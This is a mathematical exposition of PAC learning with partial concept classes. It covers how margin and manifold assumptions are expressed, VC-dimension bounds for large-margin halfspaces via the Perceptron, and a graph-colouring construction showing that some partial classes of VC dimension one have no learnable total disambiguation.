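# Margin and manifold assumptions in PAC learning, and the analyses built to handle them

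## PAC learning and what it means for a concept class to state an assumption

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from labelled examples. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and theorists still use it to work out how many examples a learning task needs. A task in this model is a set of candidate labelling rules, and a learner must do well whichever rule is true and wherever the data come from. People who build classifiers usually make further assumptions about the data. They may expect a margin, meaning that no data fall near the boundary between the two classes, or they may expect the data to lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside a space with many more coordinates. Photographs of animals are a common example of the second, since very few of the possible arrays of pixels are photographs of anything. Assumptions like these can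 make learning far easier, but the PAC model has no obvious way to express them because they concern the data as well as the rule.

### The model

Let X be the domain, the set of things to classify. A total concept is a function that gives every point of X the label 0 or 1, and a total concept class H is a set of such functions. The learner knows H, but it doesn't know the target concept c in H or the probability distribution D on X. It receives a sample of m independent draws from D, each draw x with its label c(x), and returns a hypothesis h, a function from X to {0, 1} that need not belong to H. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh draw x from D.

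A learner can't be expected to reach zero error from a finite random sample, because the sample may miss a rare region of X or, with bad luck, repeat a single point. The definition therefore allows an error of up to ε and a chance of up to δ that the sample is unlucky. The class H is PAC learnable if there is a learner A, and for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 a finite number m(ε, δ), such that for every target c in H and every distribution D on X, A given m(ε, δ) examples returns a hypothesis of error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

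The definition quantifies over the learner and the sample size before the target c and the distribution D, so one learner with one sample size must work for every pair (c, D). Reversing the order of the quantifiers would make the definition trivial, because a learner built for a particular c could return c without using any data.

A finite class H can be learned by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a function from H with the fewest errors on the sample. A concept whose true error exceeds ε has probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm) of making no mistakes on m examples. There are at most |H| such concepts, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes is at most |H|·e^(−εm), which is at most δ once m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. Because the target is in H and makes no mistakes, ERM also returns a concept that makes none on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, that concept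 has true error at most ε, whatever the distribution D. For a thousand concepts, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 examples are enough.

All of this assumes the realisable setting, in which some concept in H fits the data perfectly. In the agnostic setting, D is a distribution over labelled points, and H may contain no concept that fits them perfectly. The learner only has to come within ε of the error of the best concept in H.

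### Shattering and the fundamental theorem

Most classes of interest are infinite, so counting their concepts is not useful. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the right measure for them, the VC dimension. A class H shatters a finite set of points if the concepts in H produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

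Thresholds on the real line, which are 0 to the left of some cut and 1 from the cut onwards, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals (1 inside, 0 outside) have VC dimension 2, because no interval labels three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right. Linear classifiers in N-dimensional space, which label the two sides of a hyperplane differently, have VC dimension N + 1. The class of all functions on an infinite domain shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

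The fundamental theorem of PAC learning is that a total class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM then learns it. Finite VC dimension is necessary because a learner may have to guess the labels of points it hasn't seen. Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points. Let D be uniform on the set, and label each point by a fair coin flip. Some concept in H agrees with the resulting labels, whatever they are. After m examples, at least half the points are still unseen, and the learner's expected error on those is 1/2, so its expected error overall is at least 1/4. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, this holds for every m, so no finite sample size is enough.

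The other direction rests on the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, which says that a class of VC dimension d produces at most on the order of n^d of the 2^n possible labellings of n points. On a finite sample, then, even an infinite class behaves like a finite class of modest size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the training sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same source and used this bound to prove uniform convergence, which means that with high probability the training errors of all concepts in H are simultaneously close to their true errors. A concept with few training errors must then have low true error, which is enough for ERM to work. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that the sharp sample size for uniform convergence to within ε is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². This is also the best possible order for agnostic learning.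 In the realisable setting the best order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

### Why a margin is not a restriction on the class

A learning problem in this model is a pair (c, D), where c is the target concept and D is the distribution over points. Choosing a concept class H allows every pair with c in H and any distribution D. A margin assumption of width γ allows a pair only if D gives zero probability to the points within distance γ of the boundary of c, so the allowed distributions depend on the target.

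Removing concepts from the class cannot express a margin assumption. For any linear classifier, there are distributions whose data stay well away from its boundary, so every classifier remains a possible target. Removing points from the domain does not work either. Suppose the domain is the plane and the margin is 1/2. If the target's boundary is the vertical axis, the point (0, 1) lies on it, so no data may fall there. If the boundary is the horizontal axis, the same point is at distance 1 and is allowed. Every point of the plane lies on the boundary of some linear classifier, so deleting every point that is disallowed for some target would delete the whole plane.

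If the forbidden region were the same for every target, we could remove it from the domain, restrict every concept to the remaining points, and use the ordinary PAC model with all distributions on the smaller domain allowed. The same approach works for a known manifold. When the manifold is unknown, the data in any one problem still lie on a single surface, but the surface changes from problem to problem, and the candidate surfaces together may fill the space. The assumption again restricts the set of target-distribution pairs without defining a smaller domain.

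We can always ignore the assumption, and doing so is harmless when H has a small VC dimension. When H is rich, ignoring it can lead us to require more examples than necessary. For example, linear classifiers in a million dimensions have VC dimension 1,000,001, so the fundamental theorem requires a correspondingly large sample, although far fewer examples are enough when the margin is wide.

### Partial concepts

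One way round this is to build the assumption into the functions. Long (2001), in *On Agnostic Learning with {0, ∗, 1}-Valued and Real-Valued Hypotheses*, studied functions that may return a third value, meaning "don't know", and characterised which sets of these functions are learnable when the learner must compete with the best function in the set. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, built a general theory around such functions and used them to express assumptions on data. Later work such as *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) credits both papers with the idea.

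A partial concept is a function h from X to {0, 1, ⋆}, where ⋆ means undefined. Its support is the set of points where it takes the value 0 or 1, and the data never fall outside the support. For a margin assumption, each partial concept is a linear classifier that takes the value ⋆ on the strip around its boundary. For a manifold assumption, it takes the value ⋆ everywhere off the surface. Alon and colleagues also give a recipe for any assumption that can be checked on finite samples. One first specifies which labelled samples are legal, and the class then contains every partial concept whose support yields only legal samples. The definition of learning is the same as for total concepts, except that the distribution is restricted to the support of the target. The allowed distributions therefore depend on the target, which a total class could not express.

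Their formal definition of realisability is slightly broader. A distribution over labelled points is realisable by H if, with probability 1, every finite sample from it fits some partial concept in H, possibly a different one each time. A distribution can satisfy this even when every concept in H has large error on it. For example, let X be the interval from 0 to 1, and let H contain the functions that are 0 on a set of total length 1/2 and ⋆ elsewhere. Suppose points are drawn uniformly and all labelled 0. Any finite sample fits some member of H, but each member is undefined on half of the interval and so has error 1/2, since an undefined value counts as a mistake. A learner that always predicts 0 has error 0.

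Cheung, Hatami and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes*, interpret the star as "either answer will do", so the learner does not have to predict it as a third label. Their example is forecasting someone's political views from past votes, where it may be hopeless to predict their position on issues about which they have no firm opinion. In the realisable setting, this interpretation is equivalent to "no data there", because no test point has the value ⋆. If the learner did have to predict the stars, some trivial tasks would become impossible. For example, if the class contains all functions from the natural numbers to {0, ⋆}, always answering 0 solves the partial problem, but telling the 0s from the ⋆s is as hard as learning an arbitrary function.

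As with total classes, a partial class shatters a set of points if its concepts realise every pattern of 0s and 1s on the set. Stars do not count, so each of these concepts must be defined on the whole set. The VC dimension is again the size of the largest shattered set, and Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is PAC learnable exactly when this number is finite. The optimal sample sizes also have the same order as for total classes, which Zou (2026) proves for the agnostic case in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. However, the other half of the fundamental theorem, that ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, does not hold in general for partial classes.

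### Disambiguation

Partial concepts let us ask precisely whether a class of total functions could replace a partial class. A total class G disambiguates a partial class H if every finite labelled sample that fits some member of H also fits some member of G. Strong disambiguation is stricter and requires, for each partial concept in H, some total function in G that agrees with it on its entire support. The two definitions are equivalent on a finite domain. The weaker one is the natural choice for learning because a learner sees only finite samples.

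If G is learnable, its learner also learns H. Suppose a distribution is realisable by H. Then, with probability 1, each finite sample from it fits some member of H, and therefore some member of G, so the distribution is realisable by G too. The classical definition further requires members of G to have error arbitrarily close to zero on the distribution itself, which follows from uniform convergence when G is a total class of finite VC dimension. The learning guarantee for G therefore applies. G also shatters every set that H shatters, so its VC dimension is at least that of H.

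A partial class can have good and bad disambiguations, and only the best one matters. For example, the class of all functions from n points to {0, ⋆} has VC dimension 0, since the label 1 never occurs. Replacing every star with 1 gives the class of all functions from those points to {0, 1}, which has VC dimension n. But replacing every star with 0 turns all 2^n partial concepts into the same function, so the VC dimension remains 0.

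The class of all functions from X to {0, 1} disambiguates every partial class on X, but it is unlearnable when X is infinite. So the claim that total classes cannot state some assumption has to mean that no total class of suitably bounded VC dimension disambiguates the corresponding partial class. On a single infinite domain, any finite bound is suitable. On a sequence of growing finite domains, every VC dimension is finite, so the bound must also not grow with the domain. Ordinary linear classifiers disambiguate linear classifiers with a margin, but their VC dimension in N dimensions is N + 1. A useful replacement would need a bound that depends on the margin and the spread of the data and not on N.

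Alon and colleagues show that very little is gained by asking only for a total class that fits short samples somewhat better than chance. Suppose a total class G has VC dimension d, and for every sample of about d/η² points that fits H, some member of G gets at most a fraction (1 − η)/2 of the labels wrong. Given a sample of any length that fits H, and any weights on its points, some member of G beats chance on a short random draw made according to the weights. By uniform convergence, some such member also beats chance on the whole weighted sample. Since this holds for every weighting, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a single random mixture of members of G that is right more often than not on every point. A majority vote among enough draws from the mixture then labels the whole sample correctly. These votes form a total class that disambiguates H in the full sense, and its VC dimension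 is at most about d·d*/η², up to logarithmic factors, where d* depends only on G and is at most 2^(d+1). This bound can be much larger than d, but it is finite whenever d is.

### A toy case

Let X be the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each t in X, let h_t be 0 below t, undefined at t, and 1 above t. This is a small example of a margin assumption, in which the target is a cut at t and no data fall on the cut.

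| Partial concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Star replaced by 1 | Star replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | ⋆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11111 | 01111 |
| h_2 | 0 | ⋆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 01111 | 00111 |
| h_3 | 0 | 0 | ⋆ | 1 | 1 | 00111 | 00011 |
| h_4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⋆ | 1 | 00011 | 00001 |
| h_5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⋆ | 00001 | 00000 |

Each of the five points is forbidden under one target and allowed under the other four, so the assumption cannot be expressed by restricting the domain. The VC dimension of the partial class is 1. The class shatters point 2, which has label 1 under h_1 and label 0 under h_3. It shatters no pair of points, because giving the left point label 1 and the right point label 0 would require t to lie below the left point and above the right one.

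Filling in the star with either label gives an ordinary threshold. The thresholds therefore disambiguate the class, and they too have VC dimension 1, so here we can state the assumption with a total class without increasing the VC dimension. Suppose the target is h_3 and the sample shows label 0 at point 2 and label 1 at point 5. The thresholds 00111, 00011 and 00001 all fit, and ERM may return any of them. The first two are correct everywhere on the support of h_3. The third is wrong at point 4, and a larger sample will rule it out unless D gives that point very little weight. Three thresholds are enough to disambiguate all five partial concepts, since 01111 works for both h_1 and h_2, 00011 for both h_3 and h_4, and 00001 for h_5. Two functions would not be enough, because any two of h_1, h_3 and h_5 give opposite labels to some point.

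## Linear classifiers with a margin

Unlike thresholds on a line, linear classifiers in many dimensions can have a far larger VC dimension than the same classifiers with a margin.

### Orthogonal vectors

A linear classifier with weight vector w in N-dimensional space labels a point x as +1 if the inner product w·x is at least zero, and as −1 otherwise. (Using −1 instead of 0 as the second label shortens the algebra.) The boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. The region labeled +1 is called a halfspace, and so is the classifier. Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin lowers the VC dimension from N + 1 to N.

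Halfspaces shatter the unit vectors e_1, …, e_N along the coordinate axes. For any labels y_1, …, y_N, the vector w = (y_1, …, y_N) satisfies w·e_i = y_i, so it labels every point correctly. Halfspaces cannot shatter N + 1 points, because any N + 1 vectors satisfy a relation a_1x_1 + … + a_{N+1}x_{N+1} = 0 in which at least one coefficient is negative. Suppose some w gave label −1 to the points with negative coefficients and +1 to the rest. Then no term a_i(w·x_i) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive, but it equals w·0 = 0.

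The N orthogonal vectors are separable under every labelling, but only with a small margin. If w has length 1, the distance from e_i to the boundary is the size of the i-th coordinate of w. The squares of the N coordinates add up to 1, so the smallest coordinate is at most 1/√N in size. The best choice makes all the coordinates equal in size, which gives a margin of exactly 1/√N, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

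Moving the boundary away from the origin increases the margin for lopsided labellings. If only one of the vectors has label +1, a shifted hyperplane achieves a margin of just over 1/2. But when half the vectors have each label, the best margin is still 1/√N. Shattering requires every labelling, so a margin assumption with γ > 1/√N excludes this example. With a smaller γ, the assumption does not reduce the VC dimension, as Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem*.

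### The partial class

Alon and colleagues define the margin assumption through samples. A sample is (R, γ)-separable if it meets two conditions:

- All its points lie in some ball of radius R.
- The convex hull of the points with label 1 and the convex hull of the points with label 0 are at least 2γ apart.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If a sample's positive and negative points can be separated with margin γ, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between their convex hulls is at least γ from every point. Multiplying all the data by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without making the problem any easier, so the difficulty depends only on the ratio R/γ, where R is the radius of the data.

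The recipe for turning an assumption into a partial class, applied to these legal samples, gives the class H_{R,γ}. Alon and colleagues prove that its VC dimension is of order R²/γ² whenever the space has at least R²/γ² dimensions, including when it has infinitely many.

*Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which the data lie on the unit sphere. Each unit vector w defines a partial concept that equals the sign of w·x when |w·x| ≥ γ and ⋆ otherwise. The proofs are easiest when, as here, the boundary passes through the origin and the ball is centred there. The general case adds only a constant factor.

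### The Perceptron bound

Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron (1958) is an algorithm for examples that arrive one at a time. It starts with w = 0. For each point x, it predicts the sign of w·x and then receives the true label y. It replaces w with w + yx if the prediction was wrong and otherwise leaves w unchanged. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the number of mistakes is at most R²/γ², however long the sequence is. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) sets out the proof, which compares two bounds on the length of w.

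Suppose every x has length at most R, and some unit vector u, unknown to the learner, satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ on every example. Each mistake adds yx to w, so it increases u·w by y(u·x), which is at least γ. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mγ. Since u has length 1, ‖w‖ ≥ u·w ≥ Mγ.

The squared length of w also has an upper bound. After a mistake, it becomes

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because the algorithm makes a mistake only when w·x is zero or has the wrong sign. The last term is at most R². Each mistake therefore adds at most R² to ‖w‖², so ‖w‖² ≤ MR² after M mistakes.

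Combining the two estimates gives M²γ² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ MR², so M ≤ R²/γ². The argument does not use the number of coordinates, and the algorithm does not need R or γ as input.

The orthogonal vectors show that the bound is tight. If the algorithm receives e_1, …, e_N in turn, all with label −1, each new vector is orthogonal to everything already added to w, so w·e_i = 0 and the algorithm wrongly predicts +1. It makes N mistakes, and with R = 1 and γ = 1/√N the bound is also N.

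Subtracting the first point from every point and appending an extra coordinate equal to 2R handles a boundary that misses the origin and a ball of radius R with an unknown centre. The new points have squared length at most 8R², and the weight on the extra coordinate acts as a threshold. Some hyperplane through the new origin separates the new points with margin at least γ/√2, so the Perceptron makes at most 16R²/γ² mistakes.

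A mistake bound of this kind is an upper bound on the Littlestone dimension, which is the smallest worst-case number of mistakes a learner can guarantee when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class labels them all correctly. The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, because an adversary can present the points of a shattered set one by one and declare every prediction wrong. The Perceptron's mistake bound therefore limits both dimensions of the margin class.

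Without a margin, the Littlestone dimension of halfspaces is infinite even in the plane, as Blondal and colleagues point out. On an arc of a circle, a halfspace acts like a threshold with an unknown cut. An adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut might still lie and declaring the learner's prediction wrong. A margin stops this because the points would eventually come closer to the cut than the margin allows.

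### Averaging over labels

There is also a proof of the bound on the VC dimension that does not involve a learner. Mohri gives it in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines*. Suppose halfspaces through the origin shatter x_1, …, x_d with margin γ, and every x_i has length at most R. Then for each choice of labels y_1, …, y_d there is a unit vector w with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ γ for all i. Adding up these d inequalities gives

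dγ ≤ w·(y_1x_1 + … + y_dx_d) ≤ ‖y_1x_1 + … + y_dx_d‖.

So the sum of the labelled vectors must have length at least dγ for every labelling. If we choose the labels by fair coin flips, the expected squared length of the sum is ‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_d‖², because the cross terms y_iy_j(x_i·x_j) average to zero. This is at most dR², so for some labelling the sum has length at most R√d. For that labelling dγ ≤ R√d, so d ≤ R²/γ².

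If the classifier has a threshold, the argument needs equal numbers of positive and negative labels. In *The VC Dimension of Partial Concept Classes via Radon's Theorem*, Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi (2026) group 2n shattered points into pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which point gets +1 and which gets −1. The threshold and the position of the ball's centre then cancel. The label-weighted sum of the points is a sum of n differences with random signs, each of length at most 2R, so for some outcome its length is at most 2R√n. A gap of 2γ between the positive and negative points requires a length of at least 2γn. Hence n ≤ R²/γ², and no shattered set has more than 2R²/γ² + 2 points.

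The matching lower bound uses the orthogonal vectors again, scaled to length R. Take Re_1, …, Re_k with k ≤ R²/γ². For labels y_1, …, y_k, let w = (γ/R)(y_1e_1 + … + y_ke_k). Then ‖w‖² = kγ²/R² ≤ 1 and w·(Re_i) = γy_i. Every point is therefore on the correct side at distance at least γ, so the margin class shatters the set. For boundaries through the origin, the VC dimension in N dimensions is min(N, ⌊R²/γ²⌋).

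### What a margin of 0.1 is worth

Let R = 1 and N = 10,000. Ordinary halfspaces then have VC dimension 10,000, while the partial class with margin 0.1 has VC dimension 100. With or without a margin, the best sample size for VC dimension d is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the separating hyperplane with the widest margin on the sample. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) prove in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that it needs only a sample of this order for halfspaces without a margin. Ignoring constant factors, the sample sizes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 are as follows.

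| Margin γ | VC dimension for N = 10,000 | Order of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,100 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 or less | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The Perceptron gives a guarantee with no hidden constant. Suppose we run it through m random examples, then pick at random one of the m vectors w that it used to make its predictions. Each vector depends only on earlier examples, so the chance that it misclassifies the next example equals its expected error. These chances add up to the expected number of mistakes, which is at most 100 when γ = 0.1. The randomly chosen vector therefore has expected error at most 100/m, or 0.05 after 2,000 examples. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a more careful way to choose the vector, which gives a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

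After 5,000 examples, the same bound is 0.02. Without the margin assumption, the coin-flip argument behind the fundamental theorem applies to the 10,000 orthogonal vectors, so for every learner, some labelling makes the expected error after 5,000 examples at least 1/4. The assumption γ = 0.1 excludes those vectors because their margin is 0.01.

### Learning with an unlearnable class

The Perceptron's possible outputs are the ordinary halfspaces through the origin. If the first example is a point x with label −1, the algorithm wrongly predicts +1 and sets w to −x, which can point in any direction. In N dimensions, these halfspaces form a class of VC dimension N. When N is unbounded, this class is not PAC learnable, even though the Perceptron learns the margin task with a number of examples that does not depend on N.

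The two facts are consistent because PAC learning halfspaces requires success on every distribution, while the Perceptron's guarantee covers only distributions with a margin. But the fundamental theorem does not explain the Perceptron's success, because it justifies any method that fits the sample with a function from the class, and some of those methods fail in this setting.

For example, let e_0, e_1, …, e_9999 be the axes of a 10,000-dimensional space. For each i from 1 to 9,999, fix a label y_i and let x_i = 0.1·y_i·e_0 + √0.99·e_i. These points have length 1, and the halfspace with w = e_0 separates them with margin 0.1. Draw 2,000 examples uniformly from them. Now let w instead have coordinate 0 along e_0 and, for each i from 1 to 9,999, coordinate y_i along e_i if x_i is in the sample and −y_i if it is not. This halfspace fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on every other point,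 so its error is about 80% or more. ERM over halfspaces could return it. The Perceptron, with the random choice of vector, has expected error at most 5% on the same data. With enough axes, ERM can fail this way at any sample size.

Overlooking the difference between the two classes has led to mistakes in published work. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) describes an error in an earlier proof by Kontorovich, who tried to bound the capacity of combinations of linear functions by replacing each function with its sign. Halfspaces shatter every set that linear functions shatter with a margin, but in high dimensions they also shatter many larger sets, so the replacement loses the dimension-free bound.

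A total class that replaces H_{R,γ} need not consist of halfspaces, and one function can serve several partial concepts, as in the toy case. For instance, on the ball of radius R around the origin, one halfspace can serve all the partial concepts whose unit vectors lie within γ/R of its own. Finitely many halfspaces therefore suffice in each dimension N, but their number grows exponentially with N, so counting them again gives only a bound of order N on the VC dimension.

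Alon and colleagues tried other geometric constructions and found that the VC dimension always depended on the dimension of the space. They left open whether any total class could disambiguate H_{R,γ} with a VC dimension bounded in terms of R and γ alone. Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé (2026) showed in *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation* that none can.

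## A class of VC dimension one that no learnable total class contains

In 2021, five years before the proof for the margin class, Alon and colleagues found a partial class of VC dimension 1 that no learnable total class can replace. Their example comes from graph theory, and it settled a question from the study of adversarially robust learning, where classifiers must handle deliberately altered inputs.

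### A question from robust learning

Suppose an adversary can replace each test point x with any of k corrupted versions, which the learner knows in advance. The adversary picks the version with the largest loss, so the learner's loss on x is the maximum of k losses. The number of training examples needed then depends on how rich the class of all such maxima is.

If the losses are 0 or 1, the maximum is a logical OR, and a classical result bounds the VC dimension of a class of ORs by about log k times the sum of the k separate VC dimensions. If the losses are real-valued, a threshold for each point and a gap γ turn each function into a partial concept. The concept labels a point 1 if the function is at least γ above the threshold, 0 if it is at least γ below, and ⋆ otherwise. A class of real-valued functions thus becomes a partial class, and the largest VC dimension over all choices of thresholds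 is the original class's fat-shattering dimension, the standard measure of richness for real-valued classes.

The maximum of k functions exceeds a threshold by γ exactly when at least one of them does, and falls below it by γ exactly when all of them do. So if each of the k partial classes had a disambiguation of small VC dimension, the ORs of those total functions would disambiguate the class of maxima, and the classical bound would apply. Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour asked in 2019 whether such disambiguations always exist, with a VC dimension at most proportional to that of the partial class. They had also claimed the bound on maxima that a positive answer would imply, but *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* reports a mistake in the proof.

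### From a graph to a partial class

A graph consists of vertices and edges that each join two vertices. In a biclique, or complete bipartite graph, the vertices form two sides, and the edges join every vertex on one side to every vertex on the other. Suppose n bicliques partition the edges of some graph, so that each edge belongs to exactly one of them. Let L_i and R_i be the two sides of the i-th biclique. A vertex may appear in many bicliques, but not on both sides of the same one.

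Alon and colleagues use the numbers 1 to n as the domain, one for each biclique, and turn each vertex v into a partial concept c_v. The value c_v(i) is 0 if v is in L_i, 1 if v is in R_i, and ⋆ if v is in neither. In the learning task, the target is a hidden vertex, and each example gives a biclique that contains it and the side the vertex is on.

Two partial concepts conflict at a point if one has value 0 there and the other has value 1. The concepts c_u and c_v conflict at i exactly when u and v lie on opposite sides of the i-th biclique, so that biclique contains the edge uv. Since each edge belongs to exactly one biclique, the concepts of adjacent vertices conflict at exactly one point, and those of non-adjacent vertices never conflict.

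This limits the VC dimension to 1. To shatter two points, a class needs one concept that is 0 at both and another that is 1 at both, and those two concepts would conflict at two points. Every single point is shattered, because every biclique has a vertex on each side.

A disambiguation has at least as many functions as the chromatic number of the graph. A proper colouring gives adjacent vertices different colours, and the chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that allows this. Given a disambiguation, let the colour of each vertex v be a total function from it that agrees with c_v wherever c_v is defined. The concepts of adjacent vertices conflict somewhere, so no total function can agree with both, and the colouring is therefore proper.

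One function per colour is also enough. Vertices of the same colour are pairwise non-adjacent, so their concepts never conflict and a single total function can agree with all of them. The smallest disambiguation therefore has exactly as many functions as the graph needs colours.

The triangle, with vertices a, b and c, is the simplest case with more than one biclique. The first biclique has a on one side and b and c on the other, so it contains the edges ab and ac. The second is the single edge bc.

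| Vertex | Point 1 | Point 2 | Total functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | ⋆ | 00 or 01 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 11 |

All three vertices are adjacent, so a triangle needs three colours, and every disambiguation of the three concepts needs three functions. Replacing the star with 0 gives 00, 10 and 11, a total class that still has VC dimension 1 because it lacks the pattern 01. For a complete graph on n + 1 vertices, we can remove one vertex at a time and let each biclique join the removed vertex to all those remaining. Filling the stars with 0 then gives n + 1 thresholds, which also have VC dimension 1. To force a larger VC dimension, we need graphs whose chromatic number is much larger than the number of bicliques.

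### Graphs that need many colours

Noga Alon, Michael Saks and Paul Seymour had conjectured that no such graphs exist. They proposed that a graph whose edges can be split into n bicliques never needs more than n + 1 colours. A total class of VC dimension 1 on n points has at most n + 1 functions, so the conjecture amounts to the claim that partial classes built from bicliques obey the same limit after disambiguation.

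*A note on the Alon-Saks-Seymour problem* (Fox, 2026) gives some of the history. Gao, McKay, Naserasr and Stevens verified the conjecture for n up to 9, so it has no small counterexample. Huang and Sudakov refuted it in 2012 with graphs that need at least a constant times n^(6/5) colours. This lower bound is too small for learning theory, because a total class of VC dimension 2 can already have about n²/2 functions. Proving that the VC dimension must grow without limit requires graphs whose number of colours eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

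Mika Göös found such graphs in 2015. By 2021, Balodis, Ben-David, Göös, Jain and Kothari had raised the number of colours to n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) removes the o(1) and obtains n^(c·log n) colours for some constant c > 0, which is the largest possible number apart from the value of c.

These graphs begin as Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to 0 or 1. Balodis and colleagues built a function as an OR of terms, where each term checks about w bits and no two terms are ever true together. When the function equals 1, about w bits of the input are enough to prove it. When it equals 0, a proof may need about w² bits. (These figures, and the ones below, ignore constant and logarithmic factors, including those in exponents.)

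The next step splits the information about each bit between two parties. The function becomes a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each input of the first party and a column for each input of the second. A rectangle is the set of cells where some chosen rows and columns meet. About 2^w rectangles partition the 1s in the table, but covering the 0s without including any 1s takes about 2^(w²) rectangles.

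Cheung and colleagues turn the table into a graph whose vertices are the table's 0 entries. An edge joins (x, y) to (x′, y′) if the table has a 1 at (x, y′) or at (x′, y). If a set of vertices has no edges among them, the table has a 0 wherever one of their rows meets one of their columns. In a proper colouring, the vertices of each colour therefore lie in a rectangle of 0s, so the graph needs about 2^(w²) colours. Each rectangle of 1s gives a biclique, with the 0 entries in its rows on one side and the 0 entries in its columns on the other.

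These bicliques cover every edge, but cover some twice. The doubly covered edges form a graph that can be partitioned into at most the square of the original number of bicliques. Either this graph needs at least the square root of the original number of colours, or the original graph restricted to some set of vertices with no doubly covered edges between them does. Squaring the number of bicliques and taking the square root of the number of colours change only the constants in the exponents. With n = 2^w bicliques, 2^(w²) colours is n^(log₂ n).

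Alon and colleagues concede that their short proof gives little insight into the partial class it produces, because the graph comes from a series of reductions, some of them unintuitive. Nobody would choose this class to model data. They wanted a natural class with the same property and suggested linear classifiers with a margin as a candidate.

### From many functions to infinite VC dimension

The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma converts a large number of functions into a large VC dimension. In its exact form, it says that a total class of VC dimension d on n points has at most

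C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

functions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. This sum is at most (n + 1)^d.

The proof counts the sets that the class shatters, including the empty set, which every non-empty class shatters. For any point x, the class divides into the functions that are 0 at x and those that are 1 at x. The whole class shatters every set that either part shatters. If both parts shatter the same set S, the whole class also shatters S together with x, which neither part shatters. So the whole class shatters at least as many sets as the two parts combined. Repeating the division until each part contains one function shows that a class shatters at least as many sets as it has functions. No shattered set has more than d points, which gives the bound.

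Let H_n be the partial class built from a graph with n bicliques that needs n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) colours. If a disambiguation of H_n has VC dimension d, then (n + 1)^d must be at least the number of colours, so d is at least (log n)^(1−o(1)). Pabbaraju's graphs improve this lower bound to a constant times log n. The bound grows slowly but without limit, even though every H_n has VC dimension 1.

Alon and colleagues combine the classes H_n into a single class, H_∞, by giving each H_n a separate set of points, leaving its concepts undefined elsewhere, and taking the union. H_∞ still has VC dimension 1 because no concept is defined on points from two different sets. Any total class that disambiguates H_∞ must also disambiguate every H_n, so its VC dimension is infinite.

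H_∞ is therefore learnable, and Alon and colleagues show that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, but every total class that contains it is unlearnable. By the majority-vote argument described earlier, no total class of finite VC dimension can even beat chance by a fixed amount on all short samples that fit H_∞. Alon and colleagues also use these classes to show that ERM and bounded-size sample compression can fail for partial classes.

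### How many functions are enough

The number of functions needed for a disambiguation cannot grow much faster than in this example. Alon and colleagues prove that, for some constant C, every partial class of VC dimension d on n points has a disambiguation with at most n^(C d log n) functions. For d = 1, Pabbaraju's lower bound matches this up to the value of C.

The proof fills in the stars of each partial concept h with a procedure that goes through the points in order and keeps a list of the concepts that are still possible, starting with the whole class. At each point x, the procedure predicts 0 or 1 according to which group shatters more sets, the listed concepts that are 0 at x or those that are 1 at x. If h is undefined at x or the prediction is right, the prediction becomes the value at x and the list stays the same. If the prediction is wrong, the procedure uses the true value h(x)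 instead and keeps only the concepts with that value at x on the list.

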